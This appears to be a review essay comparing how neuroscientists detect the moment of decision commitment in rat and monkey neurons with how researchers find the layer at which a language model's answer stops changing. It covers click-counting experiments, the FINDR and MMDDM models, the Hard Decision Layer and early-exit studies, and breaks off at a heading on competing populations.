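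Better models did not settle whether neurons step or ramp. *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (2019) allowed for more realistic spiking and still found more neurons that stepped, but then extended the ramping model. Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, describe such comparisons as finding equal fractions of stepping and ramping neurons.

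Single neurons may be the wrong place to look for the timing of a decision. Latimer and colleagues themselves noted that a population can ramp even if its neurons step at different times within a trial. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* later provided evidence of population ramps from simultaneous recordings of many LIP neurons. The editors of eLife judged it convincing that single-trial activity in LIP follows the decision variable of the drift-diffusion model. Stepping in single neurons and ramping in the population could both be real, but neither result shows when the animal made up its mind.

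### Rats that count clicks

In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the moment of commitment in the joint activity of populations of neurons. The term nTc comes from their experiment, in which rats turn towards the side that has played more clicks.

A rat put its nose into a central port and had to keep it there for 1.5 seconds. After a delay of 0.5 to 1.3 seconds, loudspeakers on its left and right began to play clicks at random times, about 40 per second in total. The clicks stopped at the end of the 1.5 seconds, so they lasted between 0.2 and 1 second. On the easiest trials one side averaged 39 clicks per second and the other 1, and on the hardest the rates were 26 and 14.

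The rat could not answer early, so when it moved is weak evidence of when it decided. Because the clicks were brief and random, the recordings included both moments just after a click, which show how input affects the population, and gaps between clicks, which show how the population changes without input.

The researchers implanted Neuropixels probes, thin shafts with many recording sites, in 12 rats. Each probe recorded an average of 318 neurons per session. Together, the probes covered six regions of the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure below the cortex involved in selecting actions. Rats need at least three of these regions to perform the task. The analysis used only neurons whose firing differed reliably between left and right choices, typically about a tenth of those recorded.

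### FINDR: a flow field from spikes

To see how the population moved, Luo and colleagues used a deep-learning method called FINDR (flow-field inference from neural data using deep recurrent networks). It assumes that a few hidden variables, written together as the vector z, account for the decision-related activity of all the neurons, and that they obey

dz/dt = F(z, u) + η

where u stands for the clicks and η for noise. FINDR has to work out both z and F from the recordings. One network takes in a whole trial's spikes and clicks and proposes a path for z. Each neuron's firing rate is a weighted sum of the coordinates of z plus a baseline, passed through a function that keeps the rate positive. A second network, F, has to predict each next step of the path from the present z and the present click alone. Training adjusts everything together until the path reproduces the spikes and F reproduces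 the path. The rat's choice plays no part.

The trained F assigns a velocity to every point in the space of z, like a chart of ocean currents. This is the flow field, and it splits into two parts:

autonomous part = F(z, 0)

input-driven part = F(z, u) − F(z, 0)

In an invented example, z moves at (0.1, 0) near the starting point without a click and at (1.1, 0.1) with a click from the right. The click contributes (1.0, 0.1), far more than the autonomous part. Near the right-hand edge of the space, the velocities are (0.1, 0.9) without the click and (0.3, 0.9) with it. The click adds only (0.2, 0) there, and z travels mainly along the second axis with or without it. In the real comparison, Luo and colleagues also weighted a click's effect by how often clicks occurred at each point, since most moments contain none.

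The recordings showed much the same pattern, and two hidden variables were enough to describe them. In a representative session with 96 choice-selective neurons, the average paths for left and right moved apart along a nearly straight line for about 330 milliseconds, driven mainly by the clicks. Then they turned sharply and continued in a largely perpendicular direction, driven mainly by the autonomous part. This change from input-driven to autonomous motion appeared consistently in the 27 sessions that had enough neurons and good enough performance for the analysis. In the representative session, a simple classifier predicted 89.7% of the choices from the final value of z, even though FINDR had never received the choices.

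In three existing theories, by contrast, autonomous dynamics hold the state near a line from the outset, and evidence accumulates along that line. A version of FINDR restricted to those theories fitted the recordings less well than the unrestricted version.

Luo and colleagues called the first direction the evidence accumulation axis and the second the decision commitment axis. Their 2023 preprint, *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode underlie perceptual decision-making*, defined the second axis as the line between two attractors, one for each choice. The published version defines it only by the direction of the autonomous flow late in the decision. This is a weaker claim, because a flow can carry the state toward one side without returning it there after a perturbation. Researchers have since reanalysed these recordings to examine the split between input-driven and autonomous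 change, as discussed below.

### MMDDM: a bound and a switch

A flow field describes the usual course of a decision but gives no time for a particular trial. For that, Luo and colleagues built a simpler model with far fewer parameters, the multimode or minimally modified drift-diffusion model (MMDDM). Its decision variable z is a single number, which changes every 10 milliseconds:

z(t+1) = z(t) + u(t) + η(t), as long as z(t) lies between −B and B

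z(t+1) = B or −B, once z has reached that bound

Here u(t) is the input from clicks on the right minus the input from clicks on the left. The effect of each click varies randomly and is smaller when other clicks came shortly before. As in the ordinary drift-diffusion model, clicks have no effect once z reaches a bound. The sign of z at the end of the trial gives the choice.

The new part concerns how neurons represent z. A neuron's firing rate is

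rate = h(w z + b)

where h keeps the rate positive and b collects influences unrelated to the decision. The weight w has one value, w_EA, while evidence accumulates and another, w_DC, after commitment. Every neuron has its own pair of weights, but all of them switch at the same moment, when z reaches a bound. The table gives the product w z for three invented neurons, with the bound at 4.

| Neuron | w_EA | w_DC | z = 1 | z = 2 | z = 3 | z = 4 (bound) |
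|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Neuron A ramps to the bound, B steps, and C ramps and then drops back. A single event in the population can therefore make some neurons ramp and others step, which may be why neuron-by-neuron comparisons gave mixed results. In the 65 sessions where the model estimated the weights reliably, 1,116 neurons were roughly like A, 414 were more like B, and 1,529 more like C.

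If w_EA and w_DC are equal for every neuron, the MMDDM reduces to an ordinary drift-diffusion model. The version with the switch predicted held-out data better than the ordinary model in the vast majority of sessions. According to the preprint, it also did better in every brain region than a model with two attractors and a model in which evidence leaks away. It reproduced the smooth curves that appear when researchers average population trajectories over trials. In the model, each trial's trajectory turns abruptly, but the average curves smoothly because the turns come at different times.

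### Estimating nTc on a single trial

The MMDDM has three parameters for the decision variable (the height of the bound, the variability of the clicks' effects and the average starting point) and 19 for each neuron. For each session, Luo and colleagues fitted all the parameters together to the spikes and the rat's choices. They then used the fitted model to calculate the probability that z was at a bound at each time step of a trial, given that trial's clicks, spikes and choice. The nTc is the time when this probability rises above 0.8. Other thresholds gave similar results.

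A simplified calculation shows how spikes sharpen the estimate. Suppose the clicks make it 30% likely that z has reached a bound by 400 milliseconds. One neuron should fire about 2 spikes in the latest window if the rat is still undecided and about 5 if it has committed. Suppose it fires 6, which is about 12 times as likely after commitment as before it. The odds of commitment then rise from 0.43 to 5.2, a probability of 84%, which is enough to cross the threshold. The actual calculation combines all the selected neurons and time steps, so it can infer commitment even when no single neuron is this informative.

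Luo and colleagues could infer a commitment time on 34.7% of trials. These times varied widely and were not tied to the start or end of the clicks or to the movement, which could come a second or more later. On the other trials, the rat may not have committed before the clicks ended, or the recorded neurons may have carried too weak a signal.

The pattern of detections partly fits the first explanation. Stronger evidence should bring z to a bound more often, and nTc was more common on easy trials. For evidence of a given strength, noise should have worked against the evidence more often on trials without an nTc, and the rats were less accurate on those trials. But the fitted model predicted more detections than the recordings yielded, so this explanation does not fully account for the missing two thirds.

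### Clicks after the nTc

If the rat has made up its mind at the nTc, later clicks should not affect its choice. To test this, Luo and colleagues needed trials with enough clicks on both sides of the estimated moment, so they kept only those in which the nTc fell at least 0.2 seconds after the clicks began and at least 0.2 seconds before they ended. That left 9,397 of 55,057 trials, or 17%, from 115 sessions.

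They lined these trials up by the nTc and used logistic regression to estimate how strongly clicks at each moment influenced the choice. Clicks had a clear influence before the nTc, but their weight fell abruptly to zero after it. When the researchers lined trials up by the start of the clicks instead, the weight changed smoothly and the drop disappeared, just as the steps disappear from the average in the first table.

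Decoding alone could not show this result, because it can predict a choice that further clicks could still reverse. The nTc also differs from the start of movement planning. Activity linked to the coming movement started well before the nTc, and a rat can prepare to turn left while still listening to the clicks.

### What the nTc depends on

In their discussion, Luo and colleagues describe the nTc as an estimate based on the stimulus and the neurons' firing rates. According to their methods section, they also use the rat's choice, both to fit the model and to calculate the nTc for each trial. The nTc is therefore not an independent measurement of when the choice became fixed.

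This makes the test with late clicks less strict than it looks. Suppose a rat hears a burst of clicks on the left late in the trial and turns right. Under the model, that choice is most likely if z had already reached the right-hand bound, so the calculation gives more probability to an early commitment. If the late clicks had come from the right, the same choice would have been likely even without a commitment. Trials with an nTc will therefore have disproportionately many late clicks on the side opposite the choice, which lowers the estimated weight of late clicks. Some of this reduction would occur even if the neurons carried no information about commitment.

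The size of the effect depends on how much the spikes add to the estimate. In an example trial, the clicks and the choice alone gave only a rough estimate of the commitment time, and adding the spikes made it much more precise. So using the choice probably didn't produce the whole drop, but it may have made the drop look cleaner. A stricter test would estimate the nTc from clicks and spikes alone and then check whether later clicks still predict the choice. The regime change in the FINDR analysis doesn't have this problem, because FINDR never used the choices.

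The estimate also depends on the model's assumption that every neuron switches at the same instant. The MMDDM would still return one time step if the population reorganised over 150 milliseconds, or region by region. The model outperforms those without a switch, which shows that something changes during the decision, but not that the change is instantaneous.

Some of this would be easier in a language model, where researchers can read every unit exactly and don't have to reconstruct a hidden state from irregular spikes. The test with late clicks is harder to transfer, because new words arrive between tokens and not between layers. A direct analogue of the nTc therefore fits more naturally on the token clock.

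### One curved path or two regimes

Genkin and colleagues studied another kind of decision and arrived at a different picture. Two monkeys looked at a static checkerboard of red and green squares and touched a target of the more common colour as soon as they were ready. Electrodes recorded from the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. The model again has a single decision variable, x, but here it moves like a ball on a landscape:

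dx/dt = −D dΦ/dx + √(2D) ξ(t)

The potential Φ(x) is the height of the landscape at x. The first term makes x roll downhill, and the second adds random jolts, with D setting their strength. The trial ends when x reaches the boundary for one of the two choices. Each neuron has its own tuning function, which gives its firing rate at every value of x and can have any shape. A neuron may, for instance, fire most when x is halfway to a boundary. Genkin and colleagues inferred both the landscape and the tuning functions from the spikes, without using the monkeys' choices.

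The landscapes had nearly the same form whether the researchers fitted the model to one neuron or to a whole population. Each landscape sloped down steadily from the starting point towards the correct choice and had a barrier on the way to the wrong one. Errors occurred when noise pushed x over the barrier. A model in which all neurons shared the same x explained the spikes about as well as, or better than, separate models for each neuron. It also predicted the choice with a median accuracy of 90% in one monkey and 73% in the other, and in both it outperformed a logistic regression trained directly on the choices.

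Genkin and colleagues conclude that these neurons neither step nor ramp in the sense of the earlier dispute. In previous models, a neuron's firing rate could only rise or only fall as the decision variable increased. A neuron with a more complicated tuning function fits neither description, so comparing stepping and ramping models may classify it almost arbitrarily.

Their account could also explain the sharp turn in the rats' trajectories without a switch. If the population follows one curved path, methods that look for straight axes will find one axis early in the decision and another later. FINDR fit significantly better with two hidden variables than with one in 21 of the 27 sessions, but this does not rule out a single variable with curved tuning, because FINDR's one-variable model only allows firing rates that rise or fall steadily as the variable increases. The individual trajectories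 that FINDR reconstructs are better evidence against a single curved path, because they spread over a two-dimensional area.

The two experiments are hard to compare on this point. The checkerboard in the premotor experiment never changes, so it provides no separate pulses of evidence, and Luo and colleagues note that the premotor method cannot yet infer the effects of input. The method also does not identify a moment of commitment. On a correct trial, x moves downhill without crossing any barrier, and in the model the decision ends when the monkey responds.

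Monsalve-Mercado and Miller (2025), in *The geometry of the neural state space of decisions*, describe dynamics closer to the two regimes in the rats. They analysed large recordings from monkey LIP during a moving-dots task in which the monkeys responded when ready. The trajectories of single decisions lay on a curved two-dimensional surface, with slow and fast decisions taking different routes across it. During an initial deliberation stage, the trajectories were noisy and similar for both choices. They then became much less noisy and diverged sharply during a commitment stage. The deliberation stage was less pronounced in faster decisions.

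A circuit model suggested that, at the transition, activity changed from mostly sensory-driven to mostly circuit-driven, as in the rats. The model also predicted that the monkeys' eye movements would fall further short of the target on slower trials, and the recordings confirmed this. Monsalve-Mercado and Miller take the change in what drives the activity from their circuit model, whereas Luo and colleagues estimated it from the neurons' responses to individual clicks.

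### Other markers of commitment

Neural activity also reorganises around the time of commitment in other species and brain areas. Thura, Cabana and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions*, recorded from three cortical areas and two deeper structures in monkeys. A transition between deliberation and commitment was among the four strongest components of the activity. Goldring, De and colleagues (2026), in *Population-level temporal decoding and dynamical structure in frontostriatal circuits during decision making*, trained rats to withdraw from a port when a stream of clicks sped up. Population activity stayed within a stable set of patterns while the rats listened, then changed to a different set around the response. The change was larger in the frontal orienting fields than in the striatum. Because these rats responded as soon as they had decided,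 the change could reflect the decision, the movement or both.

Only one of these lines of work manipulated the brain to test whether deliberation would still end. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) compared LIP with the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. Average activity in the two areas was similar but differed on single trials, where the colliculus produced a large burst that began about 150 milliseconds before the eye movement. According to Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute, when the researchers chemically inactivated the colliculus on one side, the monkeys seemed to have trouble ending deliberation for one of the choices but not for the other. In the rats, nobody has manipulated the switch that the nTc is meant to detect.

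In a newer task, monkeys signal that they have decided before they report what they decided. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, monkeys watched moving dots and, when ready, looked at a blue target unrelated to either answer, which made the dots disappear. They then reported the direction by looking at one of two red targets. The first eye movement provides a time for the end of deliberation that doesn't depend on neural activity or the monkey's choice, although it includes the delay needed to start the movement. The recordings cover 3,566 LIP neurons over 31 sessions, so researchers could use such a task to check a neural estimate of commitment against the first eye movement.

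## Finding the layer at which an answer stops changing

Luo and colleagues tested commitment in rats by checking whether later clicks still swayed the choice. In transformers, researchers have mostly looked for the layer after which the model's preferred answer stays the same, which is easier to measure. They read a preference from every layer, usually with the logit lens, and use a rule to choose one layer. Different groups use different rules, which can give widely separated layers on the same data.

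### Four rules applied to one question

Suppose a 12-layer model answers C to a multiple-choice question. The table shows invented probabilities for the four letters after each layer, along with C's rank among them. It leaves out the rest of the vocabulary.

| Layer | A | B | C | D | Rank of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 22% | 24% | 16% | 2 |
| 2 | 35% | 23% | 27% | 15% | 2 |
| 3 | 31% | 21% | 33% | 15% | 1 |
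| 4 | 37% | 26% | 22% | 15% | 3 |
| 5 | 39% | 25% | 16% | 20% | 4 |
| 6 | 42% | 17% | 28% | 13% | 2 |
| 7 | 44% | 10% | 38% | 8% | 2 |
| 8 | 41% | 7% | 47% | 5% | 1 |
| 9 | 24% | 4% | 69% | 3% | 1 |
| 10 | 12% | 2% | 85% | 1% | 1 |
| 11 | 5% | 1% | 93% | 1% | 1 |
| 12 | 3% | 1% | 95% | 1% | 1 |

C first takes the lead at layer 3. A rule based on the first lead, like the one in *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions*, puts the commitment there, even though C drops to last place at layer 5.

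The settling layer is 8, because C leads there and at every later layer. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, defines it in effect as

s = min { l : top(k) = top(L) for every k ≥ l }

where top(k) is the highest-ranked token at layer k and L is the last layer.

C's rank improves most steeply at layer 6, from fourth place to second. A rule based on the steepest change in rank therefore selects layer 6, where A is still more probable than C, at 42% to 28%. If the rule used probability instead of rank, it would select layer 9.

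The remaining rule sets a threshold. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025), the model answers at the first layer where the leading label's probability exceeds a preset value. A threshold of 90% gives layer 11, while 40% gives layer 6 and the answer A. A minimum margin over the runner-up would work the same way.

Only the threshold rule works without knowledge of the final answer. It resembles the bound in the drift-diffusion model in this respect, and in both cases a lower threshold gives faster answers and more errors. But a transformer keeps computing after it reaches the threshold unless the software stops it, and the remaining layers can still reverse the ranking.

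### The Hard Decision Layer

Aravindan and Kejriwal make the strongest claim, arguing that each model picks its answers to multiple-choice questions at one fixed layer, its "Hard Decision Layer" (HDL), whatever the subject. They tested four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), QASC (combining facts), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level material). They drew 100 random questions from each dataset, cut each question to four answer options, and told the models to output only a letter.

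To find the layer, they noted which letter the model finally chose for each question and recorded that letter's rank among the four at every layer. They then averaged the ranks over the 100 questions. The HDL is the layer at which this average, r(l), falls most steeply:

HDL = the layer l with the largest r(l−1) − r(l)

(Their printed equation has the two terms the other way round, which would select the steepest rise, but the accompanying text describes a fall.)

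| Model | Layers | Dataset | HDL | Accuracy before | Accuracy at HDL | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | CommonsenseQA | 25 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | QASC | 25 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | SuperGPQA | 25 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | QASC | 18 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | SuperGPQA | 23 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
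| Mistral 7B | 32 | QASC | 20 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | SuperGPQA | 20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 40 | QASC | 32 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 40 | SuperGPQA | 33 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Before the HDL, accuracy is mostly close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. In Qwen it then jumps almost to its final value. In Llama the jump on QASC is about two thirds of the total gain, and later layers add another 0.15. With only 100 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of up to 0.05, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

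The HDL is the same on all four datasets for Qwen and Mistral. On SuperGPQA it moves by one layer in Granite and by five in Llama. SuperGPQA has the hardest questions, and Llama's final accuracy on them is not far above guessing, so there may be no clear decision for the rule to detect. Aravindan and Kejriwal tested only Qwen and Llama with three or five options instead of four, and the HDL did not change in either model.

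They also fine-tuned these two models on 8,000 to 10,000 further questions per dataset, using LoRA, a method that adds small adjustments to a model's weights. Qwen's HDL stayed at 25. Llama's stayed at 18 on three datasets and moved from 23 to 18 on SuperGPQA. Aravindan and Kejriwal conclude that the HDL reflects the models' architecture and that fine-tuning does not affect it.

The fine-tuning result doesn't establish the claim about architecture. Light fine-tuning leaves most of what a model learned in its original training in place, so the layer's position could come from that training, as the skill itself certainly does. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested saved versions of the open model Olmo 7B on multiple-choice questions whose answers were stated in the prompt. The model's accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000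 training steps, with no change in architecture.

### How many questions change at that layer

Averaging can make abrupt steps look gradual, as it does with neurons, and an average can fall abruptly even if some questions show no such fall. The accuracy figures don't show how abrupt the change is, because Aravindan and Kejriwal describe them in one place as values at neighbouring layers and in another as averages over all the layers on either side.

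Their rank figures are more useful. They give the mean and standard deviation of the final answer's rank at the HDL and just before it. Since only four ranks are possible, these two numbers narrowly bound the share of questions on which the final answer already ranked first.

For Qwen on CommonsenseQA, the final answer's mean rank before layer 25 was 2.42, with a standard deviation of 1.07, which is possible only if that answer ranked first on roughly 16% to 34% of the questions. At layer 25 the mean was 1.01 and the standard deviation 0.10, so the final answer ranked first on 99 of the 100 questions. It must therefore have moved into first place at that layer on at least 65 questions, which shows that the switch is real and that most questions share it.

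For Llama, by contrast, the same calculation puts the final answer first at layer 18 on about 64% of the QASC questions. On MMLU-Pro, where the mean rank is 1.97 and the standard deviation is 1.05, the share is between 39% and 53%. So on around half of the MMLU-Pro questions, a different letter still ranked first at the layer where the decision had supposedly been made. The mean rank falls most steeply at layer 18, but the answers to many questions settle later. A histogram of the layer at which each answer settles would show how much later.

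### Choosing an option and finding its letter

To answer "C", a model has to choose an option and work out which letter stands for it. Researchers who track only the letters cannot tell when the model chose the option.

The option labels affect the result. When Aravindan and Kejriwal repeated the QASC test with the labels i, ii, iii and iv, Qwen's HDL stayed at 25, but its accuracy rose from 0.57 at that layer to 0.77 at the last. With the letters A to D, accuracy had risen only from 0.70 to 0.72. The questions and options were the same in both versions, so the labels should have made little difference if layer 25 were simply where the model chooses between the options.

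In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) tried to separate the two steps in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They trained linear probes to predict the winning option from the states at several token positions, using school science questions with options labelled A to D. The winner was readable in the middle layers at the newline after the last option, but became clearly readable only in late layers at the tokens just before the answer.

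Then they shuffled the letters, left the option texts in place and tested the same probes again. At the newline, the probes could no longer predict the correct letter but still identified the position of the winning text. Just before the answer, probes on late layers predicted the correct letter but recovered the position poorly. A model may therefore have singled out an option at an earlier token position, before the logit lens at the last position shows any preference between letters.

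It is less clear whether the model uses the signal at the newline. Wong and colleagues copied only the probe's directions from one prompt's states into another's. This had almost no effect on the answer when done at the newline, but a strong effect when done at the opening bracket immediately before the letter. In a separate test, they copied whole states at the newlines after individual options, matching the options by content. This restored between 70% and 102% of the difference in the correct letter's score. Those positions therefore matter to the answer, but the winner probe seems to miss the form in which the model uses the information there.

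Wiegreffe and colleagues located the two steps at the last position of Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers. They ran two versions of a question with the correct option in different places, then copied the state at one layer from the second run into the first. Copying the state at layer 24 was enough to switch the answer, and they traced the effect to a single attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer's attention step). The logit lens showed the largest gains for the chosen letter later, at layers 26 and 29.

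When they kept the correct option in place and changed the labels from letters to numbers, the decisive layer was 29. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the answer and layer 29 encodes the label at that position. With the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, then switched abruptly to the right label at layer 29. A rule that picks the layer with the steepest change might well have picked layer 29, although the model had probably chosen the option several layers earlier.

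In Llama 3.1 8B the two steps seem to lie closer together. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) looked for attention heads that compare the last token with the newline after each option. They scored each option by the dot product of the head's query vector at the last token and its key vector at that option's newline, and took the highest-scoring option as the head's choice. The four most reliable heads were in layers 16 to 18, and Aravindan and Kejriwal put the HDL of the instruction-tuned version at 18. Disabling all heads of this kind reduced accuracy to near chance, so the model depends on them.

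*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) similarly distinguishes heads that read the content of the options from the "correct letter heads" that Lieberum and colleagues found in Chinchilla, which retrieve the label at a late stage. The HDL in Llama may mark when the chosen option reaches the last position. In a model like Olmo, the same rule could instead pick the later step of converting the choice into a label.

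Neither step makes the answer final. On HellaSwag, a dataset of sentence completions, the best single head that Tulchinskii and colleagues found in the base Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 64% of the time. The model's own output was correct 39% of the time, so the model lost many correct choices between that head and the output.

### Results for single statements and tokens

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* reports commit layers for individual items that had no answer letters. Each item was a true statement whose final word the model could reach only through an intermediate fact. The commit layer was the first layer at which the logit lens ranked that word's first token above every other token in the vocabulary.

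| Model | Layers | Statements whose answer ranked top | Range of commit layers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 7 of 20 | 24–27 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 16 of 20 | 20–28 | 25 |

The median is layer 25 in both models, but that layer is 89% of the way through Qwen and 78% of the way through Llama, so the match is mostly a coincidence of numbering. The medians also exclude the statements whose answer never ranked first, which were 13 of the 20 in Qwen. For those statements, the model may have given a different word a higher probability, or the lens may have failed to decode the answer.

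All 16 of Llama's commit layers come after layer 18, the HDL that Aravindan and Kejriwal found for the same model on three datasets. The comparison is loose, because a word has to outscore the whole vocabulary while a letter has to outscore only three others. Still, commit layers that range from 20 to 28 are hard to reconcile with a single commitment layer for all tasks. The preprint treats its commit layer as a property of the readout and does not claim that the model has decided there. The rule identifies only the first layer at which the answer leads, so it does not show whether the answer kept that lead.

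Hu applied the stricter settling rule to every token that six open models generated in response to nine prompts. In five of the models, more than half the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. Across all six, the share ranged from 33% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20b, where the median token settled 87% of the way through the layers. The probabilities usually began to concentrate on fewer candidates in the middle layers, before the top token settled.

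Repetition in the generated text may have influenced these figures. Hu always took the most probable next token, which can make a model repeat itself, and in one run of 2,048 tokens the Llama base model used only 45 distinct tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the answer might settle at an early layer. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss-20b also repeated itself a lot and still settled late.

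### Early guesses

A token can be the top prediction at an early layer just because it is common. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer of Pythia 6.9B were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced around 80% of these early predictions.

Common words create a problem for rules that look for the first layer at which the final answer ranks top. When the model's final prediction was a word such as "the", that word first ranked top at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. The early lead of "the" may show only that the model guesses common words before it has processed the context. Common words also settled earlier when the researchers used the last layer at which a token entered the top rank, but this may mean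 that the default guess happened to be right.

In names of several tokens, the first token takes the most layers to settle. In three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token became the top-ranked prediction at around layer 27 of Pythia's 32 on average, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Once a model has written "New", it has already made much of the choice, so a low settling layer for "City" reflects a decision made earlier in the text.

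In multiple-choice tasks, the model first identifies what kind of answer the prompt calls for. The researchers took the state at one layer while Pythia judged the sentiment of a sentence and copied it into the same layer while the model answered a question labelled A to D. When they copied the state at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. When they copied it at a layer after a transition around the middle of the network, the model answered "positive" or "negative". The later layers then select one of the allowed answers, and the top letter often changes in these layers. So if a readout finds A to D at the top of the vocabulary halfway through the network, the model has identified the answer format, but the top letter may not be its final answer.

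These results suggest that harder predictions use more layers, but *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the depth of processing did not change with the complexity of the input. The paper measured this depth by intervening on the layers to see how much later computation depended on earlier results. It also found that the second half of the layers does not build further on intermediate results from earlier ones. These findings can be consistent with the earlier results, because an easy word may be readable at an earlier layer even if the model puts it through the same sequence of operations as a hard one. The settling layer would then vary with difficulty even though the amount of computation did not.

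### Stopping the model early

If an answer is final at layer 18, the later layers should be unnecessary. Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that developers could remove up to 44% of Llama's layers for multiple-choice tasks and keep competitive accuracy. But in their own results, Llama's accuracy on QASC is 15 points lower at layer 18 than at the final layer, which makes this suggestion doubtful.

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested early stopping under unusually favourable conditions in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*. They compared the scores for the whole vocabulary at each layer with the model's final scores, which a real system would not have in advance, and stopped as soon as the two were similar enough. They chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers without lowering accuracy by more than 5 percentage points.

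| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.3% | 4.5% |

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions and GSM8K of math word problems. Even if the final scores were known in advance, most of these models could skip almost no layers. Wei and colleagues also examined Pythia 12B at several stages of training and found that its middle layers became less like its final output as training went on. Instruction tuning had a similar effect on Qwen3 4B. The depth at which an answer becomes visible therefore depends partly on training, which is further evidence that the HDL is not purely architectural.

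This is limited evidence about commitment because the test requires similar scores across the whole vocabulary. A model's top token could stop changing long before the scores of thousands of other tokens do.

The reverse can also happen. Of the six models in the table, gpt-oss-20b allowed the most early stopping, yet in Hu's data its top token settled later than in any other model. Wei and colleagues found that its scores as a whole resembled the final ones from early on, while tokens with nearly equal probabilities kept changing rank.

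Some of the late change in the answer comes from the readout. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method, SimLens, that keeps only the start token's and last prompt token's states at an intermediate layer and passes them through the model's remaining layers. The last position can then no longer draw directly on the question, yet SimLens gave more accurate answers than the logit lens, which applies the output step directly to the same layer. By that layer, the last position had already collected much of the information it needed, although the logit lens could not yet decode an answer from it.

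There is also causal evidence for at least some of the late change. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* found that the answer's probability often rises sharply near the final layers. The study removed the direction corresponding to the answer token from the states at four depths and checked whether the model's answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse. In a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the answer changed in up to 55% of cases on a logic task, with a clear peak in the late layers. In two 7-billion-parameter models, the highest figures were 23% and 38%, and the results do not support a general rule that the late layers matter most.

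## Testing for attractors by pushing the state

A settling layer shows that an answer stayed the same when nobody interfered with the model, but not how easily a disturbance at that layer could have changed it. Neuroscientists test this in brain circuits by briefly pushing the population state off course and watching where it goes. If the state comes back, or moves to the endpoint of the other choice, the circuit behaves as if it had attractors, which would help explain why animals stick to their decisions. Researchers have begun to push the states of language models in the same way, but it is harder to tell what counts as coming back in these models.

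### A system with two resting points

The simplest example has one variable and the rule

x(t+1) = 1.4 x(t) − 0.4 x(t)³

The rule leaves x unchanged at −1, 0 and +1. Let +1 stand for the choice "right" and −1 for "left". In the table, the system is at rest at +1 until a push of 0.7 or 1.2 moves it toward −1. The last column applies the 0.7 push to a perfect integrator, whose rule is x(t+1) = x(t).

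| Steps after the push | Two attractors, push of 0.7 | Two attractors, push of 1.2 | Integrator, push of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.41 | −0.28 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.55 | −0.38 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.70 | −0.51 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.84 | −0.66 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.94 | −0.81 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.98 | −0.92 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 1.00 | −0.98 | 0.30 |

x recovers from the small push within seven steps. The large push carries x past 0, so x settles near −1 and the choice flips. Close to +1, each step shrinks a small deviation to about a fifth of its size, which makes +1 an attractor. Close to 0, each step enlarges a deviation by about 40%, so x stays at 0 only if it is exactly there. Every starting value between 0 and 1.8 leads to +1, so this range is in the basin of attraction of +1. The boundary between the two basins is 0. In systems with more variables, the boundary usually contains a saddle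 point, which attracts the state along some directions and repels it along others.

Commitment in such a system is a matter of degree. At x = 0.3, a push of 0.4 to the left flips the choice, while at x = 0.98 the same push has no lasting effect. Contrary evidence can still reverse the choice as the state moves deeper into a basin, but it takes more of it. In the drift-diffusion model, nothing can reverse the choice after D has reached a bound.

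### Two populations that compete

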